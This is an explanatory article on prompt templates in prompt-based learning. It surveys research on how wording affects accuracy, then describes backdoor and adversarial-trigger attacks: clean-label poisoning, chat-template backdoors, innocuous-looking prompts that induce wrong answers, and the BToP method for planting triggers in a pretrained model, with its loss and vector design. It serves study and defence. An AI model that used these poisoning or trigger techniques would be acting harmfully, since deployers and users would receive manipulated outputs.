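# Prompt templates in prompt-based learning and the attacks they make possible

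## Why prompt-based learning adds text to every input

Prompt-based learning gets a language model to do a task by putting extra text around each input. A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large amount of writing, to predict which words belong where in a passage. If an engineer gives the model a film review followed by the words "It was", the model's prediction of the next word is a fair indication of whether the reviewer liked the film. The added text can be a phrase like that one, a longer instruction or a few solved examples. Some methods instead add learned numbers that don't correspond to any words. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the early work, gave the approach its name.

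Chat assistants also put every user message inside other text before it reaches the model. The output depends on both the message and the added text, so anyone who can alter the added text can influence the output. Since 2021, researchers have published a series of attacks that exploit this. Prompt-based learning adds the text because of a weakness in the method that came before it.

### The older method: a new output layer

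In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google introduced the recipe that was standard before prompting. They trained a model, also called BERT, on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The training program picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage, replaced most of them with a placeholder called the mask, and adjusted the model to get better at recovering the originals.

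A model trained this way can fill in blanks, but it has no output that means "positive review" or "negative review", so a second stage, fine-tuning, adds one. The engineer puts a special marker in front of the text, takes the vector *C* of *H* numbers that the model computes for that marker, and multiplies it by a new matrix *W* with one row for each of the *K* classes. This gives one score per class. A softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which produces class probabilities that add up to one: softmax(*CW*ᵀ). The engineer trains *W* and the rest of the model together on labelled examples.

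With enough labels this worked very well. BERT set new records on eleven language tasks, the largest of which had 392,000 training examples. The larger version of BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so Devlin and colleagues ran the fine-tuning several times and kept the best run.

The problem is that *W* starts out as random numbers, which reflect nothing the model already knows about words like "great" or "awful". Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, note that a plain two-class task adds 2,048 new parameters to RoBERTa-large, a model of the same family as BERT. In their few-shot setting, all of these parameters must be learned from 32 labelled sentences.

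The older method also has a more basic limitation, since it has no place for a description of the task. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) shows why this matters with three restaurant remarks. The first praises a pizza and has label 1. The second complains that better sushi costs half as much and has label 2. The third, which has no label yet, calls a pizza average and not worth the price. It should get label 1 if the task is to sort remarks by dish, but label 2 if the task is to find remarks about prices. No learner, human or machine, can tell from the two labeled examples which task is meant, but one sentence describing the task would make it clear.

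### Turning the task back into word prediction

In prompting, the engineer rewrites the input so that the model's existing output, a prediction about words, answers the question, instead of adding a new output to the model. Liu and colleagues describe this in three steps.

First, a prompting function turns the input *x* into a prompt *x′* = *f*(*x*). It uses a prompt template, which is fixed text with an input slot X and an answer slot Z. One example is the template "X Overall, it was a Z movie." Given the input "I love this movie.", the function fills X and leaves Z open.

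The second step is a search. The engineer fixes a set 𝒵 of permitted answers, say "excellent", "good", "OK", "bad" and "horrible", and the program places each candidate *z* in the open slot and looks up how probable the model finds the completed text. With θ standing for the model's parameters, the usual choice is the candidate with the highest probability:

*ẑ* = argmax over *z* in 𝒵 of *P*(*f*_fill(*x′*, *z*); θ)

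For translation or summarising, 𝒵 is the whole language, and the program may sample an answer according to the model's probabilities instead of taking the most probable one.

The last step maps the answer *ẑ* to the output *ŷ* that the application needs. In translation the answer is already the output, but classification needs a table that matches answers to labels, such as "excellent" to the top rating. Schick and Schütze named this table the verbalizer, and theirs assigns exactly one word to each label. Others allow several words per label and add up their probabilities, though Gao and colleagues found no significant gain from doing so.

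The same three steps cover quite different tasks. These examples come from the survey by Liu and colleagues:

| Task | Template | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | X The movie is Z. | great, fantastic |
| Topic | X The text is about Z. | sports, science |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | X₁? Z, X₂ | Yes, No |
| Summary | X TL;DR: Z | free text |
| Translation | French: X English: Z | free text |

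A sentiment example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Take the review "I would see it again tomorrow", the template "X It was Z." and a verbalizer in which "great" means positive and "terrible" means negative. The model spreads its probability for the open slot over its entire vocabulary. Suppose "great" gets 0.30 and "terrible" 0.06, with the other 0.64 going to words such as "fun", "long" and "okay". The program ignores the other words and divides each label word's probability by the sum of the two, which is the rule that *Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020) gives:

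positive: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.06) = 0.83
negative: 0.06 / (0.30 + 0.06) = 0.17

Schick and Schütze start from the model's raw scores and apply a softmax to the label words alone. The result is the same because the total over the full vocabulary cancels.

This division keeps only the ratio between the label words' probabilities. A model that gave "great" 0.0030 and "terrible" 0.0006 would produce the same 0.83 and 0.17, even though neither word is at all likely there, so you can't tell from the final score that the template suits the input badly. Someone who wants a negative verdict on this review also only has to make "terrible" more likely than "great", even if both words remain unlikely.

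The engineer can use the model this way without any training, which researchers call the zero-shot setting. In prompt-based fine-tuning, the engineer trains the model further on labelled examples wrapped in the template, so that it puts more probability on the correct label word. This adds no new parameters, since the weights that score "great" and "terrible" already exist from pretraining. Devlin and colleagues had noticed a mismatch in their own method, where the mask appears throughout pretraining but never during fine-tuning. Prompt-based fine-tuning removes this mismatch because the template has a mask in the answer slot.

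Adding a prompt template can improve accuracy when there are few training examples. Gao and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with prompt-based fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large, using 16 examples per class and averaging over five random draws of the examples. On a standard set of film-review sentences, ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.4% accuracy and prompt-based fine-tuning with the "It was" template reached 92.7%. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy was 48.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 77.2% with prompt-based fine-tuning. Both methods used the same model and training examples, so the difference comes from how the task was posed.

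Schick and Schütze found an even wider gap on a news-sorting task with four categories. With ten labelled examples, ordinary fine-tuning reached 25.0% accuracy, no better than guessing, while their own method reached 87.5%. The template doesn't account for all of that gap, because their method also used a large pool of unlabelled articles. But even without training on the task, the model averaged 69.5% using only hand-written templates. With 1,000 labelled examples both methods reached 86.9%, so on this task the added text helped most when labels were scarce.

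### Where the blank goes

The position of the answer slot depends on the kind of model. A cloze prompt has its blank inside the text, with words on either side. It suits models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which were pretrained to fill blanks using the context on both sides. Schick and Schütze use a cloze template to spot contradictions: "Mia likes pie? ____, Mia hates pie." The verbalizer is a convention that someone has to write down. Here it should map "Yes" to agreement and "No" to contradiction, but the printed example has the two words the other way round, which looks like a slip.

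In a prefix prompt, the answer follows all the given text, as in "French: X English: Z". This form suits models that read from left to right and produce one token at a time, such as the GPT series. Most current models work this way, so *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger survey, covers only prefix prompts. The attacks on classifiers from the early 2020s mostly involve cloze prompts, while the attacks on chat models involve prefix prompts.

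The meaning of "prompt" has varied. Liu and colleagues use it for the template with the input filled in and the answer still missing, while Gao and colleagues use it for the template and the label words together. Schulhoff and colleagues point out that in "Translate English to French: llama", only "llama" would be the prompt in the terminology of the 2020 GPT-3 paper, whereas in newer papers the prompt is the whole string. The newer usage is safer to assume.

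### Written, searched and learned templates

People wrote the first templates by hand, relying on intuition. To classify restaurant reviews from one to five stars, Schick and Schütze tried phrases such as "All in all, it was ____." and used "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great" as the label words for the blank. They could not tell in advance which phrase would work best, so they trained a separate model for each and combined the predictions. Researchers went on to study how much the choice of words matters and whether the words have to make sense.

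Other researchers had a program search for the template. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) starts with a row of masks next to the input. At each step, the program estimates which vocabulary items would most raise the probability of the correct labels if they replaced one of the added tokens. It bases this estimate on the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. It then tests the most promising candidates on a batch of training examples, keeps the best one and repeats. For film reviews and RoBERTa-large, the search produced "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", followed by the blank. With this template and no change to the model's weights, accuracy was 91.4%, against 85.2% for the template the researchers had written themselves. With BERT, it was 82.3% against 63.2%.

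A person would not have written that string and could not tell from reading it what it is for. Shin and colleagues call the added words "trigger tokens". They adapted their search from Wallace and colleagues (2019), who used it to find short sequences that push a model towards a chosen prediction. The method is the same whether the goal is the correct answer for every input or one wrong answer for every input, except that the program maximises a different quantity. In the literature on attacks, "trigger" nearly always means text added to cause a wrong answer.

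A third group of methods adds vectors to the input instead of words. A language model first converts each token of a text into an embedding, a vector of numbers that it looks up in a table. A template written by hand or found by search can only use vectors from that table. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that training can set to any values, placed before or among the embeddings of the input. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) represents an input of *n* tokens as a matrix *Xₑ* with *n* rows and the soft prompt as a matrix *Pₑ* with *p* rows. The model processes the two stacked together, [*Pₑ*; *Xₑ*]. Training changes *Pₑ* and keeps the model's weights fixed.

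Soft prompts let one model serve many tasks, with a small, easily shared file of numbers for each. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model for every task, and the largest model tested, a version of Google's T5, has 11 billion parameters. A soft prompt five tokens long has 20,480. With prompts of 100 tokens, the largest model matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, but smaller models performed worse with prompts than with full fine-tuning.

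The trained vectors are hard to inspect, however. Lester and colleagues looked up the real words nearest to theirs. When training started from the embeddings of the class names, those names were usually still recognisable at the end. Otherwise, the researchers found the result hard to interpret.

One of their side experiments bears on why added text works. T5's original pretraining had the model fill gaps in text that contained special gap markers, so its training included no ordinary text without them. Soft prompts worked badly on this version. Only two of the five model sizes gave good results, and on many tasks the middle sizes never learned to produce a valid label. Further pretraining on plain continuation of text, for up to 100,000 steps, improved results at every size, though the largest model worked even without it. A prompt relies on what the model learned in pretraining, so it can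 do little when the task resembles nothing in that training.

### Who writes the text, and how it travels

People share templates because they are short, reusable and independent of any one program. The best-documented early collection is PromptSource, which Nayak, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *PromptSource*, describe as both an editor and a public library. In January 2022 it held 2,052 English prompts for 170 datasets. Almost 50 people from ten countries had contributed, many through an open hackathon, and the guidelines asked for five to ten different wordings per dataset. Researchers used part of the collection to train the T0 family of models as well as to prompt them.

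PromptSource templates are written in Jinja, a language that web developers use to generate pages. A template for the sentence-pair task might read "If {{premise}} is true, is it also true that {{hypothesis}}?", and the software replaces the names in braces with fields from the dataset. Jinja also has conditions and string functions, and Nayak and colleagues call it a complete programming language, although their guidelines encourage contributors to keep the logic simple. Another contributor reviewed each template before it joined the library. The quality standards were natural wording, a task that a non-specialist adult can understand, and correct notes on the valid answers.

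Software developers now write most templates for their own applications. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025) examines templates from open-source projects on GitHub and finds recurring components and placeholders, arranged in a few common patterns. Many of these templates are in public repositories, where other developers can copy them.

### The same parts in a chat model

In modern applications, the template is usually a plain instruction. Schulhoff and colleagues give the example "Classify the tweet as positive or negative: {TWEET}", where a program replaces {TWEET} with each tweet. The model answers in free text, so a small piece of code, which they call an extractor, replaces the verbalizer and reduces "This phrase is positive" to "positive".

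Applications can add more text around that instruction. The company or person who runs the application can put a system prompt before the conversation, with directions on how the model should behave. The application then holds the exchange as a list of messages, each with the role of system, user or assistant. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates*, chat models, like other language models, "continue a sequence of tokens", so the list has to be flattened into one sequence before the model can use it.

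A chat template is a small program that inserts control tokens, which mark where each message begins and ends and whose it is. The model learns to respond to these tokens during training. Model makers chose different tokens, and Hugging Face warns that a model given the wrong ones performs drastically worse. Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* explains that the template is stored with the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. The template is therefore included in the model's download. Like the entries in PromptSource, it is a string of Jinja, according to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*.

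Before the model processes a user's question, a chatbot application may insert it into its own template, add a system prompt and apply the chat template. The model receives the result as one sequence, in which only the markers show who wrote each part, and the markers are themselves tokens.

### Terms for the attacks, and four parties

A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone has planted in a system and that stays dormant until a chosen signal, the *trigger*, appears. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a whole prompt or a vector. Early work on language models put backdoors in the weights, but *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes one in the chat template that leaves the weights unchanged. An *adversarial trigger*, by contrast, works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker finds it by searching, much as AutoPrompt finds its templates.

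Attackers usually plant a backdoor in a classifier through its training data. A *poisoned example* is a training example that the attacker has altered so that the model learns to respond to the trigger. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify reviews containing the trigger as positive, the *target label*. The crude approach is to add the trigger to negative reviews and relabel them as positive, but a person who checks the data can notice the false labels. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that really are positive, so every poisoned example keeps its correct label and the model learns to associate the trigger with that label.

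Two figures measure the result. *Clean accuracy* is the accuracy on test inputs without the trigger, and it has to stay close to that of a model that hasn't been attacked, or the owner will suspect something. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output. If the attacker adds the trigger to 500 negative reviews and the classifier labels 490 of them positive, the rate is 98%. The count should exclude reviews that were already positive. If it included them, a trigger with no effect would still score about 50% with an accurate classifier on a test set that is half positive.

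Four parties may control the text around an input or what the model does with it. The model supplier trains the model and publishes or sells it, and so determines how it responds to any given wording. The template supplier writes or passes on a template, a soft prompt or a chat template. This supplier need not be the model's maker, since anyone can repackage an open model and upload it again. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* observes that open models have no equivalent of the signed records that mature software projects use to trace a file from build to deployment. The deployer chooses the model and the template, writes the system prompt and, for a classifier, often fine-tunes the model, sometimes on data from strangers. The user fills the input slot and usually sees none of the surrounding text. One company can fill the first three roles, as when a laboratory runs its own chatbot,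 while a small firm that downloads a repackaged model and copies a template from a public repository relies on strangers for both.

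## How much the wording of a template matters

Prompted classifiers learn well from a few examples. Templates usually help them, but often for reasons that have little to do with what the words mean. Three studies from 2021 found this by replacing the template's words with others or leaving them out, to test whether a template is necessary and whether it must describe the task.

### How many labelled examples a template is worth

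Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on eight language tasks, using either a new output layer or a template. They used training sets ranging from 10 labelled examples to the full dataset, with four runs at each size and 1,892 runs in all. At each size, they recorded the best accuracy reached with that many examples or fewer.

A gap in accuracy is hard to compare across tasks, because one extra point might take ten more examples on one task and a thousand on another. Le Scao and Rush therefore asked how many more examples the new output layer needs to reach the same accuracy. Let *n*_layer(*a*) and *n*_template(*a*) be the number of examples each method needs for accuracy *a*, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the lowest and highest accuracy that both methods reach. The template's advantage is the average difference over that range:

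advantage = 1/(*a*₂ − *a*₁) × ∫ [*n*_layer(*a*) − *n*_template(*a*)] d*a*, taken from *a*₁ to *a*₂

Suppose a model with a new layer needs 300 labelled examples to reach 70% accuracy and 900 to reach 80%, while a model with a template needs 100 and 300. The difference grows from 200 examples to 600. If it grows evenly with accuracy, it averages 400, so the template is worth 400 labelled examples.

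Le Scao and Rush also ran a control that kept the template but replaced the label words, such as "yes" and "no", with random first names. The table gives both results as the number of examples gained over a new output layer.

| Task | What the model decides | Normal label words | First names as label words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 |
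| BoolQ | Yes or no to a question about a passage | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 |
| MultiRC | Which answers about a passage are right? | 384 ± 378 | 309 ± 320 |
| COPA | Which sentence is the cause or effect? | 288 ± 242 | not tested |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 |
| WSC | What does a pronoun refer to? | 281 ± 137 | not tested |
| CB | As MNLI, with only 250 examples | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
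| WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 |

The template helped on seven of the eight tasks, although for COPA and MultiRC the uncertainty is nearly as large as the gain. The largest gain, on MNLI, is equivalent to less than 1% of that dataset's 392,702 examples, so the benefit matters mostly when labeled examples are scarce.

The template hurt performance on WiC. A model with a new output layer needed 424 fewer examples than the prompted model to reach the same accuracy, and even meaningless names worked better than the normal label words. Schick and Schütze had already reported that prompting failed on this task.

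With first names as the label words, prompting kept almost all of its advantage on MNLI, because the model had enough examples to learn what each name stood for. On CB it lost most of that advantage, and on RTE it did worse than a new layer. The wording of the template mattered less than the meaning of the label words. When Le Scao and Rush compared several templates for the same task, the differences were mostly smaller than those between repeated runs of one template. The exception was BoolQ with few examples, where one template was clearly better. The headline figures use the best template for each task, which slightly favours prompting.

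### Leaving the words out

In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021) removed all the template's words but kept the verbalizer. Their null prompt is the input joined to a mask, so a film review is followed directly by a blank, without "It was" in between.

They trained RoBERTa-large and ALBERT on 16 examples per class, used another 16 to decide when to stop training, and averaged the results over ten random draws. The scores here are for RoBERTa and show accuracy in per cent, except for CB, MRPC and QQP, which use F1, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

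| Task | New output layer | Null prompt | Written template |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 51.0 | 59.9 | 63.9 |
| CB | 74.3 | 91.2 | 90.6 |
| MNLI | 39.4 | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 77.8 | 76.1 | 74.1 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 58.2 | 65.8 | 57.4 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 61.9 | 65.9 | 62.9 |
| RTE | 54.5 | 54.6 | 68.8 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 72.9 | 83.8 | 92.6 |

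The eight scores average about 61 for the new layer, 70 for the null prompt and 72 for the written template. For ALBERT the averages are 58, 70 and 74. Most of the gain over the older method therefore came without any added words. But on some tasks the null prompt did much worse than the written template. On RTE, RoBERTa did no better with a null prompt than with a new output layer, and on BoolQ, ALBERT fell from 73.5% with a written template to 53.7% without one.

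Logan and colleagues then combined null prompts with random label words, which left no human design in the prompt. This still beat a new output layer by a statistically significant margin on three tasks with RoBERTa and five with ALBERT. They conclude that part of the benefit comes from having the model fill in a blank using its pretrained output weights.

The only choice left in a null prompt is where to put the mask. On MNLI, the order of the two sentences and the mask made a large difference, but a small set of held-out examples was enough to pick a good order.

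### Templates about something else

If a template works as an instruction, a wrong instruction should do damage. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates to test this, mainly on RTE. Each placed different text between a premise and a hypothesis, and the model had to answer "yes" if the hypothesis followed. There were five kinds:

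- Instructive templates ask the right question, such as whether the premise justifies the hypothesis.
- Moderately misleading templates ask for a related task, such as whether the hypothesis paraphrases the premise.
- Extremely misleading templates ask for an unrelated task, such as whether the text is sports news.
- Irrelevant templates insert a remark on another subject, for instance that soup stock gets too strong if bonito flakes boil for long.
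- Null templates add nothing.

Webson and Pavlick trained ALBERT and several sizes of T5 and T0 on 4 to 256 examples. Because OpenAI's quotas severely limited fine-tuning of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Webson and Pavlick put 16 solved examples in its prompt instead. They repeated each experiment with four random draws of examples.

The irrelevant templates did as well as the instructive ones, for every model and at every number of examples. Six of the eight models did significantly worse with at least one of the two kinds of misleading template, but the kind varied. ALBERT did worse with templates that asked for a related task, while T0 did worse with those that asked for an unrelated one. GPT-3 did significantly worse with null templates but showed no significant difference among the other kinds. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge that four random draws are few and that a missing difference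 doesn't prove two templates are equal, and they rest their argument on how close the scores were.

Webson and Pavlick's null templates did much worse than their other templates overall, but this contradicts Logan and colleagues less than it seems to. RTE is also the task on which a null prompt hurt RoBERTa most in the earlier study, and Webson and Pavlick averaged over many arrangements, including bad ones. When they put the mask between the two sentences, ALBERT learned nearly as fast as with an average instructive template once it had 32 examples.

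The label words had a much larger effect than the template. With ALBERT, the best instructive template and 32 examples, reversing the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered performance by 22 percentage points. A misleading template with "yes" and "no" often outperformed an instructive one with "cat" and "dog". Even sensible substitutes such as "agree" and "disagree" slowed learning.

Webson and Pavlick reject the explanation that the models ignored the template altogether, because null and misleading templates would then have done as well as the rest. Adding a sentence about soup stock led to better performance than adding no sentence, so the added text had an effect even though it was unrelated to the task.

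### Why a chat model still needs an instruction

In these experiments the model learns the task from the labelled examples. From 32 sentence pairs with their answers, it can learn which pairs go with "yes", however the template is worded. It still needs an answer slot, and the layout must stay the same so that what it learns from one example carries over to the next. Meaningful words help, especially when there are very few examples, but a classifier of this kind can often do without them.

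A chat model usually gets no labelled examples and no further training, so the input has to state the task. If a user pastes in two sentences and nothing else, the user might want a translation, a comparison or a correction, and nothing in the input indicates which. Logan and colleagues likewise write that the prompt is extremely important only for models that have not been fine-tuned.

Webson and Pavlick tested T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, without giving it examples of the task. It scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. If it had judged grammar, it would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%, since all the sentences are grammatical. But the program compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the model could not give any other kind of answer, as a chat model that writes free text can.

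### Measurements on newer models

Models released since 2021 follow instructions far better, so these results may not carry over to them. Recent studies disagree about how much wording still matters, partly because they measure different things.

Some of the largest effects come from changes that carry no meaning. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt, and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o's score ranged from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?", but its average was 69%, so most characters lowered its score only a little.

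A collapse like that could mean that the model no longer produced the right answer, or that it gave the right answer in a form the scoring program didn't recognise. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring explains much of the reported sensitivity. They ran seven models on 12 templates and scored the answers twice, once with the conventional method, which compares the probabilities of the answer options or looks for an exact match, and once with another language model judging whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with conventional scoring and half a point with the judge. Human markers largely agreed with the judge. Hua and colleagues did not test separators, so their study doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's drop was real.

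*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent commercial models, though these now have successors. It changed the text of six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the worst change of each type, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | Added personas or emotional phrases | Paraphrase |
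|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The smallest model in this table lost over 20 points to stray characters around the prompt, while the two commercial models lost less than two. Typos and spacing changes hurt all four models. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under the most damaging word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-5 might do better with its full reasoning turned on.

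*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a reasoning model on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt only asked for the answer, another described an expert tutor and a method, and the third demanded a single letter. Across these prompts, GPT-5 scored 98.6% to 98.8% and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.8% to 98.0%. Scores this high leave little room for a better prompt to help, but a worse prompt could still have lowered them substantially, and none did. On a much harder exam, *PoTRE* (2026) reports about 40% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points across prompt variants, although the model ran inside a larger system that combines several personas.

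Average scores can stay stable across templates while individual answers change a lot. In the human marking by Hua and colleagues, only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis covering four models, Sadrieh finds that a template is rarely best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability in individual results came from how particular phrasings interacted with particular examples. A wording helps on some questions and hurts on others, so its effects partly cancel in the average.

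The choice of measure can also make this instability look dramatic. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded each test problem in about 20 ways and counted it as solved only if the model got every version right. By this standard, the accuracy of Phi-4, an open model, on grade-school maths fell from 93% to 38%. But a model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of 20 versions correctly would get all of them right only 36% of the time. The result shows that rewording can turn many correct answers into wrong ones, but the model could still be highly accurate on any single wording. Language models wrote and checked the rewordings, and Thakur and colleagues did not compare those checks with human judgement.

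There is less evidence on tasks other than exams. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 judged 234 items under five prompts, and its chance-corrected agreement with human judges ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. The paper calls this stable because the confidence intervals overlap, but they are so wide that there could still be a real difference. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in the decisions of four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 262 paraphrased questions. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), where models score recorded behaviour against an instruction, reasoning made GPT-5.1 steadier under rewording but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less steady. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats sensitivity to format in safety tests as a concern that researchers should check, since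 the evidence so far comes from tests of capability.

### What this means for security

An engineer can't tell how a template will affect a model just by reading the template. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues showed this with a search in *Spurious Prompts* (2026). They had a language model write 24 system prompts about personas, rituals or tone, and filtered out any that contained vocabulary from the task. They tried the rest on a target model, kept the best five, asked for 24 variations on those and repeated this for three rounds. The search needs only the target model's answers, not access to its weights.

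With Qwen3.5-27B, the resulting prompts averaged 73% over seven tests, while prompts that a program tailored to each task averaged 68%. On three smaller models, the resulting prompts scored within about a point of the best conventional method. The user's question still stated the task, so these results don't show that a chat model can work without being told the task.

Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that cause unwanted behaviour, and found some that made models choose option (A), answer wrongly or return even numbers, usually more reliably than a direct order did. The prompts had some relevant meaning, because the researchers had asked for themes of misdirection to get wrong answers and themes of coming first to get option (A). But none of them openly asked for the behaviour it caused, so a deployer checking for suspicious instructions could miss it.

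An attacker can also exploit a template's wording during fine-tuning. When the same template surrounds every training example, its words carry no information about the label. But if an attacker puts a particular wording only around examples of one class, that wording can become the trigger, even if it is an ordinary instruction.

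## Triggers carried from a pretrained model into every prompted classifier

Prompt-based fine-tuning needs few examples because it reuses the task the model was pretrained on, filling in blanks. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* that this similarity to pretraining is also a weakness. If a phrase misleads the pretrained model, it should also mislead the classifiers that people later build from that model, whatever their purpose.

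Researchers have tested two attacks that use such triggers. In BToP (Backdoor Triggers on Prompt-based Learning), the attacker supplies the model and plants triggers in it before publishing it. In AToP (Adversarial Triggers on Prompt-based Learning), the attacker searches an unaltered public model for phrases that disrupt its predictions. In both attacks, the attacker has the pretrained model and some ordinary text, but doesn't know the later task and never sees its training data or the finished classifier. The attacker then adds a trigger to the classifier's input. For example, adding one to a fake news story could make a detector label the story as real.

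### BToP: planting triggers before the task exists

Most backdoors connect a trigger to a label, such as "positive". A model supplier can't do this in advance, because the labels don't exist until someone downloads the model and chooses a task. BToP connects each trigger to a vector instead. Xu and colleagues adapted this idea from *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021), which describes an attack on models with a new output layer.

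To fill a blank, RoBERTa computes a vector at the mask position and converts it into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The vector normally depends on the surrounding text, but BToP trains the model to produce the same vector whenever a particular trigger is present, whatever the rest of the text says.

Let *t*ᵢ be one of *K* triggers and *v*ᵢ the vector that the attacker has chosen for it. Let *D′* be a set of sentences with one word masked, and let *F*(*x′*, *t*ᵢ) be the vector that the model computes at the mask when sentence *x′* contains the trigger. The attacker adds this loss to the training:

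*L*_B = (1/*K*) Σᵢ (1/|*D′*|) Σ ‖*F*(*x′*, *t*ᵢ) − *v*ᵢ‖₂, where the second sum runs over all *x′* in *D′*

The double bars stand for the distance between two vectors, so *L*_B is the average distance between the vector the model produces and the one the attacker wants. The attacker minimises *L*_P + *L*_B. The first term, *L*_P, is the usual loss for filling blanks, and including it keeps the model working normally on text without triggers. Xu and colleagues planted their triggers with a single pass over 30,000 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

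Suppose a company downloads this model and fine-tunes it to detect fake news. None of its training examples contain a trigger, so the training doesn't directly change the model's response to one, and the trigger still produces a vector close to *v*ᵢ at the mask. The training does change which vectors lead to "real" and which to "fake", so *v*ᵢ ends up with a label that neither the company nor the attacker chose. The attacker can find out the label by trying the trigger on the finished classifier.

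A single trigger might produce the wrong label for the attacker's purpose, such as "fake" when the attacker wants a fake story to pass. Xu and colleagues therefore planted six triggers, each a single rare token, and chose vectors for them that point in very different directions. RoBERTa-large's vectors have 1,024 numbers. There are six ways to arrange two 1s and two −1s in a row of four, and repeating each row 256 times gives six vectors of the right length. They form three pairs of exact opposites, such as (1, 1, −1, −1, …) and (−1, −1, 1, 1, …). Vectors from different pairs are orthogonal (at right angles to each other).

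A simplified classifier shows why opposites help. Suppose it scores each label word by multiplying the vector *v* at the mask by that word's weights, *w*. The difference between the two scores is then

(*w*_real − *w*_fake) · *v*

and the classifier answers "real" if this is positive and "fake" if it is negative. Replacing *v* with −*v* reverses the sign. If one trigger in a pair produces "real", the other must produce "fake". A real model applies further steps between the vector and the scores, so this isn't guaranteed for any one pair, but with three pairs it is likely that each label gets at least one trigger.

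### How well the planted triggers worked

Xu and colleagues attacked classifiers based on RoBERTa-large on six tasks: two sets of film reviews (SST and IMDB), news topics, fake reviews, fake news and hate speech. They fine-tuned on 16 examples per class, or 64 for the harder tasks of fake reviews and fake news. Each task had two null prompts and two hand-written templates. In each pair, one template had the blank before the text and the other had it after.

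Their attack success rate counts only test inputs that the classifier gets right without a trigger. An attack on one of these inputs succeeds if any trigger in the set makes the classifier get it wrong.

By this measure, BToP succeeded on 99.5% of inputs on average, ranging from 98.1% on IMDB to 100% on news topics. The poisoned model was hard to recognise from its ordinary performance. On fake reviews, for instance, its accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 85.9% for the clean model. Fine-tuning on 128 examples per class didn't remove the backdoor.

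In a task with two labels, making the classifier wrong is the same as choosing its answer. The news task has four labels, so the 100% score there is weaker evidence that the attacker can choose the answer. If one trigger always produces "sports" and another always produces "business", at least one of them is wrong for any article, so these two alone would score 100% even if the attacker could not produce "politics".

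### AToP: searching a model that nobody has altered

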